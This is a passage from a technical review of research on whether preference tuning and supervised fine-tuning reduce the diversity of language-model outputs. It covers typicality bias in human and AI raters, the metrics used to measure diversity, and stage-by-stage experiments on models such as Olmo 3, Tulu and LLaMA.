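The derivation also uses the same model as the measure of typicality and as the reference model. In practice, the reference model has usually had supervised fine-tuning, while the estimates use base models that did not generate the responses. If the two models differ, the optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a power of the base model's. This favours text typical of the base model but does not necessarily sharpen the reference distribution.

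### Typical text may be better text

Two responses with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, organisation or tone, which could explain why one is rated more helpful. HelpSteer's coherence rating, which covers clarity and consistency, correlates with helpfulness at 0.63. The regression on equal-correctness pairs did not include coherence, although the ratings were in the same dataset.

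This omission matters because Wang and colleagues measured coherence with nearly the same quantity used here to measure typicality. They scored their own models' answers by their perplexity under a Llama 2 base model, which is the exponential of the average surprise per token, and treated lower perplexity as a sign of coherence. Adding coherence to the regression would show how much of α remains, though a biased rater might also give familiar text a higher coherence score.

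Length is another possible confounder. The first few tokens of a response are hard to predict, and they lower the average log-probability less when the response is longer. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that average log-probability rose with length in reasoning data scored by a small Qwen model. If raters also like longer answers, α will partly reflect that preference. Length probably can't explain everything, because the correlation with helpfulness is only 0.26 for verbosity in HelpSteer and 0.08 for response length in *HelpSteer2* (2024).

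In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences to which a language model gave widely different probabilities. Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, because the most probable sentences were often repetitive or nonsensical. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples lay beyond that point, so raters preferred more probable text over most of the model's range. But many of the least probable sentences were gibberish, so preferring the others was not a bias. The drop in ratings at the highest probabilities also shows that a reward that rises steadily with log-probability can't be right everywhere.

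The obvious remedy is to compare texts that differ in predictability but not in quality, but such texts are hard to make. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried three methods with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Asking it for improbable stories did not make them less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature and picking the least predictable of its ordinary stories both gave less predictable text, but both methods also yielded some stories that contradicted themselves.

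The two researchers then rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which. They judged the more predictable story better in six pairs and more creative in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. Eight pairs and two raters are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result illustrates the problem that a rater who prefers the predictable story may be right.

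### Do AI judges share the bias?

Developers now often use AI judges instead of human raters, as the Olmo 3 team did for some of its preference pairs. If these judges also favour typical text, using them won't remove the bias.

Early studies found that many raters favour typical text. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found that models grading summaries favoured low-perplexity text. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that judges based on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B overrated probable sentences relative to human scores.

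Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared AI judges with people on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which users chose between two models' answers. Most of the judges whose perplexity the researchers could compute favoured low-perplexity answers, meaning text to which the judge assigned high probability, and several favoured them more strongly than the human voters did. This held whether or not the judge had written the answer. The human votes on the same answers serve as a baseline, which partly addresses the objection that predictable answers may simply be better. If people have a typicality bias too, the judges' extra preference comes on top of it.

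Familiarity doesn't explain all of the judges' preferences. When judges compared answers in different languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only modest correlations (about −0.3 to −0.4) between a judge's preference and the difference in the answers' log perplexity. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own code even among the outputs they found most predictable.

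The evidence from reward models is also mixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and compared this with the scores of five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. For individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 and could be positive or negative, so a reward model might favour one model's style and penalise another's. Because the measure subtracts how typical a response is under the panel, it tests whether reward models favour particular models' styles and provides little evidence about whether they favour typical text in general.

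Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether post-training makes a model prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. They took OLMo-2 and Zephyr models from successive stages of training and had each model judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. When asked which story was better, no post-trained judge had an estimated preference for the more predictable story that exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point. With only ten prompts, the researchers could not rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. The stories in each pair also came from models at different training stages, so the researchers couldn't separate a preference for predictability from a preference for later-stage writing.

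The wording of the question mattered more. When asked which text was more creative, the Zephyr model after supervised fine-tuning chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. The researchers suspect that it treated "creative" as "unusual". A judge's preference for typical text may therefore depend on the task and the instructions, and findings from chatbot answers may not apply to fiction.

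### From ratings to trained models

The typicality-bias hypothesis has spread faster than the evidence for it. *Verbalized Sampling* appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. In November 2026, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* called typicality bias a "root cause" of mode collapse. Skobelev and colleagues also cite the *Verbalized Sampling* result for correctness-matched answers, but neither paper repeats the measurement.

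Models can also learn clichés by imitating stories they are trained on, whatever raters prefer. In their paper on character names, Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment roughly tests the prediction that preference tuning makes text more typical. They measured how surprising the stories from each training stage were to the other family's base model. Compared with the base model's stories, OLMo-2's were 9.2% less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning and 7.0% less after DPO. Zephyr's were 24.9% and 24.0% less surprising. The shift towards predictable text therefore came before either model had trained on preference pairs. This counts against typicality bias as the main cause in these two models, though average predictability is not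 the same as variety, and other preference data might have a stronger bias.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues infer the effect on training from their formula. They also cite the success of the prompting method their paper is named after, but a prompt could restore variety whatever had reduced it. A more direct test would tune two copies of a model, one on ordinary preference pairs and one on pairs in which the winner is no more typical than the loser, and then compare their outputs. But balancing the pairs by typicality could discard real information about quality, and the resulting model might be more varied partly because it was worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a similar problem with an earlier attempt to balance preference data by length, which weakened the link between reward and length but also made the reward model less accurate.

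## What do experiments show about the diversity of preference-tuned models?

Several teams have sampled answers from models before and after tuning and compared how varied the answers are. The results depend partly on the measure, because two texts can differ in wording, meaning or the claims they make. For example, twenty phrasings of the same advice vary in wording but not in meaning.

### Ways to measure variety

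The simplest measure divides the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of outputs by the total number. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six two-word runs between them, four of them distinct, so the score is 0.67. "Time is a river" and "The hours flow like water" share no two-word runs and score 1, even though they express the same idea. Longer texts tend to score lower because they repeat more words, so many researchers compare the number of distinct n-grams with the number expected in a text of that length.

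Researchers usually trace this measure to *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015). Bland output predates preference tuning. The paper studied early chat models trained only to predict replies, which tended to give safe answers such as "I don't know" whatever the user wrote.

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The usual diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of outputs. If three answers have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the average is 0.77 and the diversity score is 0.23.

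A third way to measure diversity is to check for contradictions between outputs. A natural language inference (NLI) model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the NLI score rises with contradictions and falls with implications. "The museum is free on Sundays" and "The museum charges for entry on Sundays" raise the score because they contradict each other, even though they share a topic and most of their words. Two metaphors for time rarely contradict each other, so the score is of little use for measuring diversity in creative writing.

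Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that gives an effective number of different outputs. It starts from a table of the similarities between all $n$ outputs, with every entry divided by $n$. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of that table, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score of $n$ outputs is 1 when they are all identical and $n$ when they have nothing in common. If nine of ten outputs are identical and the tenth is completely different, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38. The inverse of the collision probability for the same set is 1.22, so the Vendi score gives rare outputs a little more weight.

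The Vendi score can also detect differences that average similarity misses. Suppose each story has one of two heroes and one of two settings, and two stories have a similarity of 0.5 if they share only one of these. One set has two copies each of two stories with nothing in common. Another has one story for each of the four combinations of hero and setting. The average similarity is 0.5 in both sets, counting each story's similarity to itself, but the Vendi score is 2 for the duplicated stories and 2.8 for the four combinations.

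*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items, varying the number of groups in a set, how evenly items were spread over the groups, and how different the groups were. Several measures did better on all three tests than average pairwise distance, the most common measure in the field. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) found that people judge variety of content substantially better than automatic measures do. Most of the experiments below rely on average pairwise distance or on n-grams, so their effect sizes are only rough guides.

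Measured diversity also depends on which outputs are compared. Diversity on one prompt is how much several answers to the same prompt differ, while diversity across prompts is how much single answers to many prompts differ. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt has no diversity on any one prompt but may have plenty across prompts. If it also sets every story on a rainy evening, whatever the user asked for, its diversity across prompts falls too.

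### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then applied RLHF with a β of 0.05, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation study. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which involves no reinforcement learning. It draws 16 summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

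To measure variety on one prompt, the researchers drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The RLHF model's summaries of a post were far less varied than the supervised model's in n-grams and embedding distance, but the two models' NLI scores did not differ meaningfully. The RLHF model's summaries were also somewhat less varied across posts, but the gap was much smaller.

Kirk and colleagues showed these results only in plots, but they gave exact figures when they repeated the experiment with OPT, another Meta model family. The table gives the figures for the largest OPT model they tested, which has 6.7 billion parameters. For OPT, they kept the best of 64 samples instead of 16.

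| Measure | One post: supervised | One post: RLHF | Across posts: supervised | Across posts: RLHF | Across posts: best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams, adjusted for length | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| NLI score | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Sixteen identical summaries would have a distinct share of about 1/16, or 0.06, so this RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time. Across posts, however, its summaries were as varied as the supervised model's. The smallest OPT model lost variety across posts, with its embedding distance falling from 0.73 to 0.63. Kirk and colleagues describe the difference across posts as evidence that RLHF models tend towards one style whatever the input, but this evidence is much weaker than the evidence of repetition on a single post.

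With LLaMA, best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied across posts as the supervised model's, measured by n-grams and embedding distance. With GPT-4 as the judge, they also beat human-written summaries more often than the RLHF model's did. So selecting by reward doesn't necessarily reduce variety across prompts. But the researchers did not report best-of-16's variety on a single post, where RLHF reduced variety most, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the reward model or the reinforcement learning caused that loss.

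They also tested instruction following, which is closer to what chatbots do, using supervised and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B from AlpacaFarm, a research project on learning from feedback. Their initial experiments found no meaningful differences in diversity, so they concentrated on summarisation. This null result is missing from the abstract and often from later citations.

Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers, and note that RLHF models tend to write longer ones. Karouzos and colleagues found no systematic link between length and embedding diversity across tasks. Answers to maths word problems and trivia-style questions had similar average lengths (137 and 142 words) but different diversity (0.128 and 0.262). These results compare different tasks, so length could still distort a comparison of two models on the same task.

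Another possible explanation is the training data. AlpacaFarm's supervised model learned from answers by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model already tuned on human feedback. If those answers lacked variety, the supervised model may have learned to give similarly uniform answers before its own RLHF began.

Kirk and colleagues also trained LLaMA summarisers with β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. A larger β produced less varied summaries of each post, and generally worse ones. In theory a larger β should preserve variety, so the drop probably came from a problem in training. The experiment doesn't support the idea that developers can restore variety just by raising β.

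### Random numbers, games and poems

On tasks that require unpredictability, a model's variety affects how well it does. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three came from successive stages of Tulu 3, an open training recipe: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's Instruct model.

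The researchers first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and on a standard statistical measure their answers were about ten or more times as far from uniform as the base models'. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning apparently amplified an existing preference.

When the models had to list ten random numbers at once, the difference in overall frequencies shrank. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu versions came closer to uniform frequencies than the base model did, but they did this by avoiding repeats, as people do when they try to look random. Only about one in 650 truly random lists has no repeated number, yet every tuned model most often produced lists without repeats. Both base models most often repeated three numbers, which is also the most common result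 in truly random lists.

In the next test, each model played 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that had access to the model's move probabilities and always played the move that beats the most likely one. In a version of hide-and-seek, the program searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

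| Player | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

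The base model was the hardest to predict in every column, though it was still far from random. The supervised version was usually second, so preference data did not cause all of the loss in diversity. In rock paper scissors, the tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. A game against such an opponent is a clean test of variety because the opponent can exploit any preference for one move, but it has only a few possible moves, and none is better than the others.

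Poetry is closer to ordinary use. West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter base, Instruct and full Tulu models write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, paid raters compared pairs of poems drawn from 15, five per model. They judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks.

The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics. If the models were equally original, this would happen by chance about once in 81 times. It never wrote the most pleasant poem, and it wrote the most preferred one on one topic. Its poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Across poems, preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

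These ratings fit the idea that training on preferences favours conventional writing. However, they measure how original the best poem looked, not how much a model's poems differed from one another. Each contest also had only 60 comparisons, fewer than the 105 possible pairs of poems, so the rankings are rough.

### Repetition within and between models

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 released models and described 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended prompts from Infinity-Chat 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity between a model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. Answers to unrelated prompts had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2.

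That baseline makes the answers look more repetitive than they are, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Highly similar answers are therefore still about two to three times as common as under this fairer baseline, but not hundreds of times as common.

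Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and saw two main groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in two sets of answers. In a set of 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, 90% compared time to a river and 3% to weaving. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% used the river and 13.6% used the weaver, and some answers gave more than one metaphor.

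The description of two groups was therefore misleading, but the answers were, if anything, more concentrated on one metaphor than they appeared in the plot. Answers about time were also unusually repetitive. Across twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for an average of about 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

These results don't show that models are more repetitive than people, who have also long compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes a human comparison, with about three people answering each prompt. In almost all the languages it covers, answers from different model families resembled one another more than answers from different people did. Three people are too few to show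 how much human answers to a particular prompt vary, but the pattern over many prompts is useful evidence.

Answers from different companies' models were also similar. In Jiang and colleagues' data, average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both models used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". Such shared phrasing may be uncommon, though. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared the distance between different models' answers with the distance between answers from the same model. Measured by embeddings, answers from different models were nearly as close as answers from the same model, but measures of shared wording separated the models much more clearly.

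Agreement between models from different companies requires a common influence, such as overlapping web text, training data written by the same chatbots, or tastes common to raters everywhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and synthetic text as possible causes but leave the question open. The tastes of one company's raters can't directly explain the agreement. Contractors who judged answers for OpenAI did not judge them for DeepSeek, so any peculiar preferences they had would make GPT-4o less like other companies' models.

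Preference tuning could still increase the agreement. Suppose two companies' base models give the same three good answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Their answers match 38% of the time. If each company's tuning squares these probabilities and rescales them, as in the earlier example of typicality bias, the answers match 50% of the time, even though the companies share no raters. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that prompts alone could make base models converge much as tuned models do, which suggests that the shared answers come at least partly from pretraining.

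### Essays written with a model's help

Repetition in a model's output matters more if it carries over into what people write. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers through Upwork to write short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3, a base model, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a feedback-tuned model. The study collected 100 essays in each condition.

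Writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. They had to request suggestions at least five times per essay. With either model, they accepted suggestions about 70% of the time, and text from the model made up roughly a third of the final essay. Differences between the essays are therefore unlikely to come from writers using one model more than the other.

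The researchers also had another language model reduce each essay to a list of key points, about seven on average. They compared the lists by their shared word sequences and grouped similar points together.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to other essays on the topic, by key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct five-word runs | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
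| Distinct key points | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more similar to each other than those in the other two conditions, while GPT-3 had no significant effect on similarity. The InstructGPT essays also had the lowest percentage of distinct key points at all four similarity thresholds used to decide whether two points were the same.

The effect was small, with average similarity about 8% higher than in essays written alone. The test for that result also treated the essays as independent, although each writer contributed to all three conditions and each pair of essays counted towards two scores. The result for distinct key points is more reliable because it comes from a permutation test, which reshuffles the data to estimate how large a difference chance would produce.

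The keystroke records help explain the loss. InstructGPT's five suggestions overlapped with one another more than GPT-3's did (0.20 versus 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the repeated phrases and points came mainly from text the model supplied. The writers' own words were about as varied as before. People did not start to write like the model in these short sessions, but the study did not follow anyone over months of use.

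Padmakumar and He attribute the difference to feedback tuning, but the two models also differed in other ways. The base model was davinci, which OpenAI released in 2020. The tuned model, text-davinci-003, came out in late 2022 and was developed from a newer base model. Comparing it with that newer base model would have been a better test of the effect of feedback tuning.

### Prompts, temperature and other differences

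A base model continues a text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Researchers have to write prompts that suit it or discard outputs that don't fit the task. Either choice can affect the measured diversity, and messy text can be mistaken for a wide range of ideas.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers from the base and Instruct versions of Qwen3-14B to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The base model's answers fell into an average of 9.3 groups per question, and the Instruct model's into 3.6. The paper attributes the difference to alignment. But it grouped answers by the two-word sequences they shared, so two answers that made the same point in different words could count as separate. The paper reports that the base model's answers were meaningful on inspection, but the average of 9.3 probably still overstates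 how many different answers the model gave.

Changing the prompt alone can have a large effect on measured diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to act as poets known for startling imagery before writing metaphors. Pooled over the models, the effective number of directions in the embeddings, a quantity closely related to the Vendi score, rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. A base model and a chat model given different prompts could therefore differ greatly by one measure because of the prompts rather than the training.

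Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the difference in diversity sampling temperature could explain. They sampled a base model at its recommended temperature of 1 and again at 0.6, the setting they used for tuned models. The lower setting cut embedding diversity by 11%, adjusted n-gram diversity by 18% and the NLI score by 3%. Embedding diversity was 62% lower in a version fine-tuned to reason before answering than in the base model, so temperature could explain only a small part of that gap. The test also changed another sampling setting, which may have partly offset the lower temperature. The larger effect on n-grams agrees with Tevet and Berant's finding that such settings mostly change a text's form rather than its meaning.

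For the same reason, raising the temperature may not restore the ideas a tuned model has lost. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026), the novelty of answers from Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout stayed roughly flat as the temperature rose, while several smaller models became more novel. The paper suggests stronger alignment as a reason but notes that confirming this would require varying the strength of alignment directly. The models also differ in size, developer and training data, and the smaller ones were also post-trained.

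A fairer comparison measures both quality and diversity at several temperatures, because a higher temperature can increase diversity just by adding mistakes. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) plots quality against diversity over a range of temperatures for base and tuned versions of LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5. These plots make it possible to compare two models at equal quality, which results from a single temperature do not allow.

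Even with suitable prompts and temperatures, comparing released models can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because chat models have usually had supervised fine-tuning too, and many have also had RLVR. Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment avoids most of these problems, because its supervised and RLHF models share a base model, prompts and a temperature. But they didn't measure the base model's diversity, so the experiment can't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

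## At which stage of training is variety lost?

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus reported that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, gave strangely uniform answers. When asked whether bugs are real, it often replied that there was no one answer. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, the model strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci chose fairly evenly. janus attributed this uniformity to RLHF, and many readers repeated the explanation.

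OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. According to its documentation, it had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. janus added a correction and removed RLHF from the post's title. The bugs example was also weaker than it looked, because a commenter who asked the question on its own found that the evasive reply had a probability of about 36% and that about half of the answers confirmed that bugs are real.

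OpenAI then released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF. In a later post, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture found that this model did not share the preference for 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model was not consistently less predictable than the two tuned models. The researchers suggested that the KL penalty restrains RLHF and that ordinary fine-tuning lacks this restraint. Four prompts are weak evidence for that conclusion, and one commenter had found text-davinci-003 far more monotonous than text-davinci-002 at writing poems.

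The episode shows that a model can become repetitive without reinforcement learning. Human preferences could still be a cause, because text-davinci-002 learned to imitate model outputs selected using labelers' ratings.

### Varied words, same answer

The disagreement over poems and numbers depends partly on what counts as variety. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) measured token-level diversity, the spread of a model's next-token predictions, separately from the diversity of its complete outputs. They did this after each step of a controlled training pipeline and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affected the two differently.

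A model's output can vary a lot at the token level without varying in plot. Suppose one model always tells the same story but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at 50 points, which adds up to 50 bits per story. Another model picks one of eight equally likely plots with its first token and then writes a fixed text for that plot, which gives only 3 bits. The first model scores far higher on the token-level measure, even though it has only one plot. When the task is to pick a random number, the token is the whole answer, so variety in tokens and variety in answers are the same.

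Later papers cite O'Mahony and colleagues for different conclusions. Karouzos and colleagues cite them for a loss of diversity at the reward step in creative tasks. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, cite them for a loss during supervised fine-tuning, mainly in small Pythia models. Both conclusions can be right if the two steps reduce different kinds of diversity.

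### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues did the most detailed stage-by-stage study, using 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One is the base model. The Think and Instruct lines each include three versions, saved after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The other six are RL-Zero models, which the developers made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

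Each version answered prompts from 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, maths and story writing. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and the researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table gives changes in embedding diversity as percentages of the base model's, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
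|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The variety lost was mainly in meaning. On story prompts, the final Think model wrote more similar stories than the base model (embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20), but in more varied wording (n-gram diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80).

These averages combine tasks that behaved very differently. The next table gives embedding diversity after each stage, in order, for five of the tasks.

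| Task | Base | Think: SFT, DPO, RL | Instruct: SFT, DPO, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.240, 0.205, 0.199 | 0.276, 0.225, 0.202 |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.319 | 0.141, 0.118, 0.146 | 0.170, 0.120, 0.113 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.090, 0.064, 0.092 | 0.282, 0.083, 0.081 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.239 | 0.095, 0.076, 0.090 | 0.218, 0.068, 0.062 |
| School maths problems | 0.172 | 0.061, 0.052, 0.051 | 0.105, 0.141, 0.078 |

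On stories, 78% of the Instruct line's total loss of diversity had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. On predicting a program's output, the figure was only 12%, and DPO caused most of the rest. On school maths, DPO increased diversity and reinforcement learning then reduced it. DPO's large average effect in the Instruct line therefore comes mostly from tasks such as summarisation and reasoning about code, and is less representative of its effect on creative writing.

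The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence than it looks that reinforcement learning doesn't reduce variety, because these models had also changed less. A model that still behaves much like the base model will naturally keep most of its variety. The RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of the school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. An AI judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's.

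The average over all tasks also hides large losses on open-ended instructions, where three of the six RL-Zero models kept only 49% to 56% of the base model's diversity, while the other three kept at least 97%. One of the models that lost about half was rewarded for following formatting instructions. It still averaged 99% over all tasks, partly because its diversity doubled on predicting program output. Reinforcement learning without preference data can evidently narrow a model's open-ended answers.

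### Two teachers or many

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to their training data. Both lines went through the same three kinds of training, but Think's fine-tuning responses came from two similar models, so it learned a narrow range of answers. Instruct's responses came from a wider range of models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

On this account, DPO had little effect on the Think line because its answers already varied little. When a model's answers are nearly alike, the preferred and rejected responses both resemble what it already writes, so the training signal is weak. The Instruct line's answers still varied enough for DPO to reduce their diversity.

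A complication is that the Instruct line starts from the fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model. The full sequence, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, was:

| Step leading to the Instruct model | Diversity afterwards |
|---|---|
| Base model | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on Think data | 38% |
| Further fine-tuning on Instruct data | 62% |
| DPO | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 34% |

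The 38% loss credited to Instruct's fine-tuning is therefore the net result of a 62-point fall and a 24-point recovery. The recovery is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can increase variety, which fits the earlier finding that it moves a model's diversity towards that of its data. But it doesn't show what the Instruct data would have done to a fresh base model. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the Instruct data left out reasoning traces and added examples in which the model calls software functions.

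The researchers tested another possible cause, reasoning before answering, by giving the Think models an empty reasoning section so that they answered directly. With reasoning suppressed, the final Think model's diversity on summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also roughly doubled on both sets of news summaries. On the other twelve tasks, it changed by less than 0.06 in either direction. The researchers report that suppressing reasoning did not restore diversity on any task, and conclude that the loss lies in the model's weights, but their summarisation results contradict this.

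Suppressing reasoning cut the quality score by 48% on one of the news datasets, so the extra variety may have come from worse summaries. The conclusion that the output format doesn't matter is reasonable for most of the tasks, but not for summarisation.

The loss attributed to each training stage also depends on the order of the stages. For example, supervised fine-tuning and DPO might each leave a base model with 40% of its diversity when used alone, and 36% when used together. Whichever came first would then appear to cause a 60-point loss, and the other a 4-point loss. Think's figures of 62 and 4 are close to these. They show that DPO removed little diversity from a model that was already narrow, but it could still have a large effect on a base model.

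### How supervised fine-tuning narrows a model

Klypa and Cherednichenko tested supervised fine-tuning without preference tuning afterwards. They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with example responses, and measured how much the words and phrases in different answers to the same prompt overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the three models that had previously only been pretrained (OLMo-2, Mistral and Pythia, each with 12 or 13 billion parameters), overlap rose from 9–12 to 22–25 on short stories and from 8–14 to 36–45 on short instructions.

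An AI judge rated the fine-tuned models' answers higher, so quality improved as variety fell. Every model's answers became more alike, except Qwen3-8B's on stories. That model had already been post-trained and kept trying to reason before answering. The researchers take this as a reason to study fine-tuning on base models.

Why would a loss that preserves variety in pretraining reduce it here? Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, explain it through the individual training step. A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. In a simplified model with separate logits for each prompt, a training step changes the logit of token $k$ in proportion to

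$$d_k-f_k$$

Here $f_k$ is the model's current probability for token $k$, and $d_k$ is 1 if token $k$ is the one in the training example and 0 otherwise.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the training example contains the third. Its logit goes up by 0.8, and the others go down by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. After one full step, the probabilities are 0.26, 0.22, 0.43 and 0.09. If the model is trained only on this example, the updates continue until the third token has nearly all the probability. Every alternative loses probability, including any that would have been just as good. In one of the paper's examples, training on "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely.

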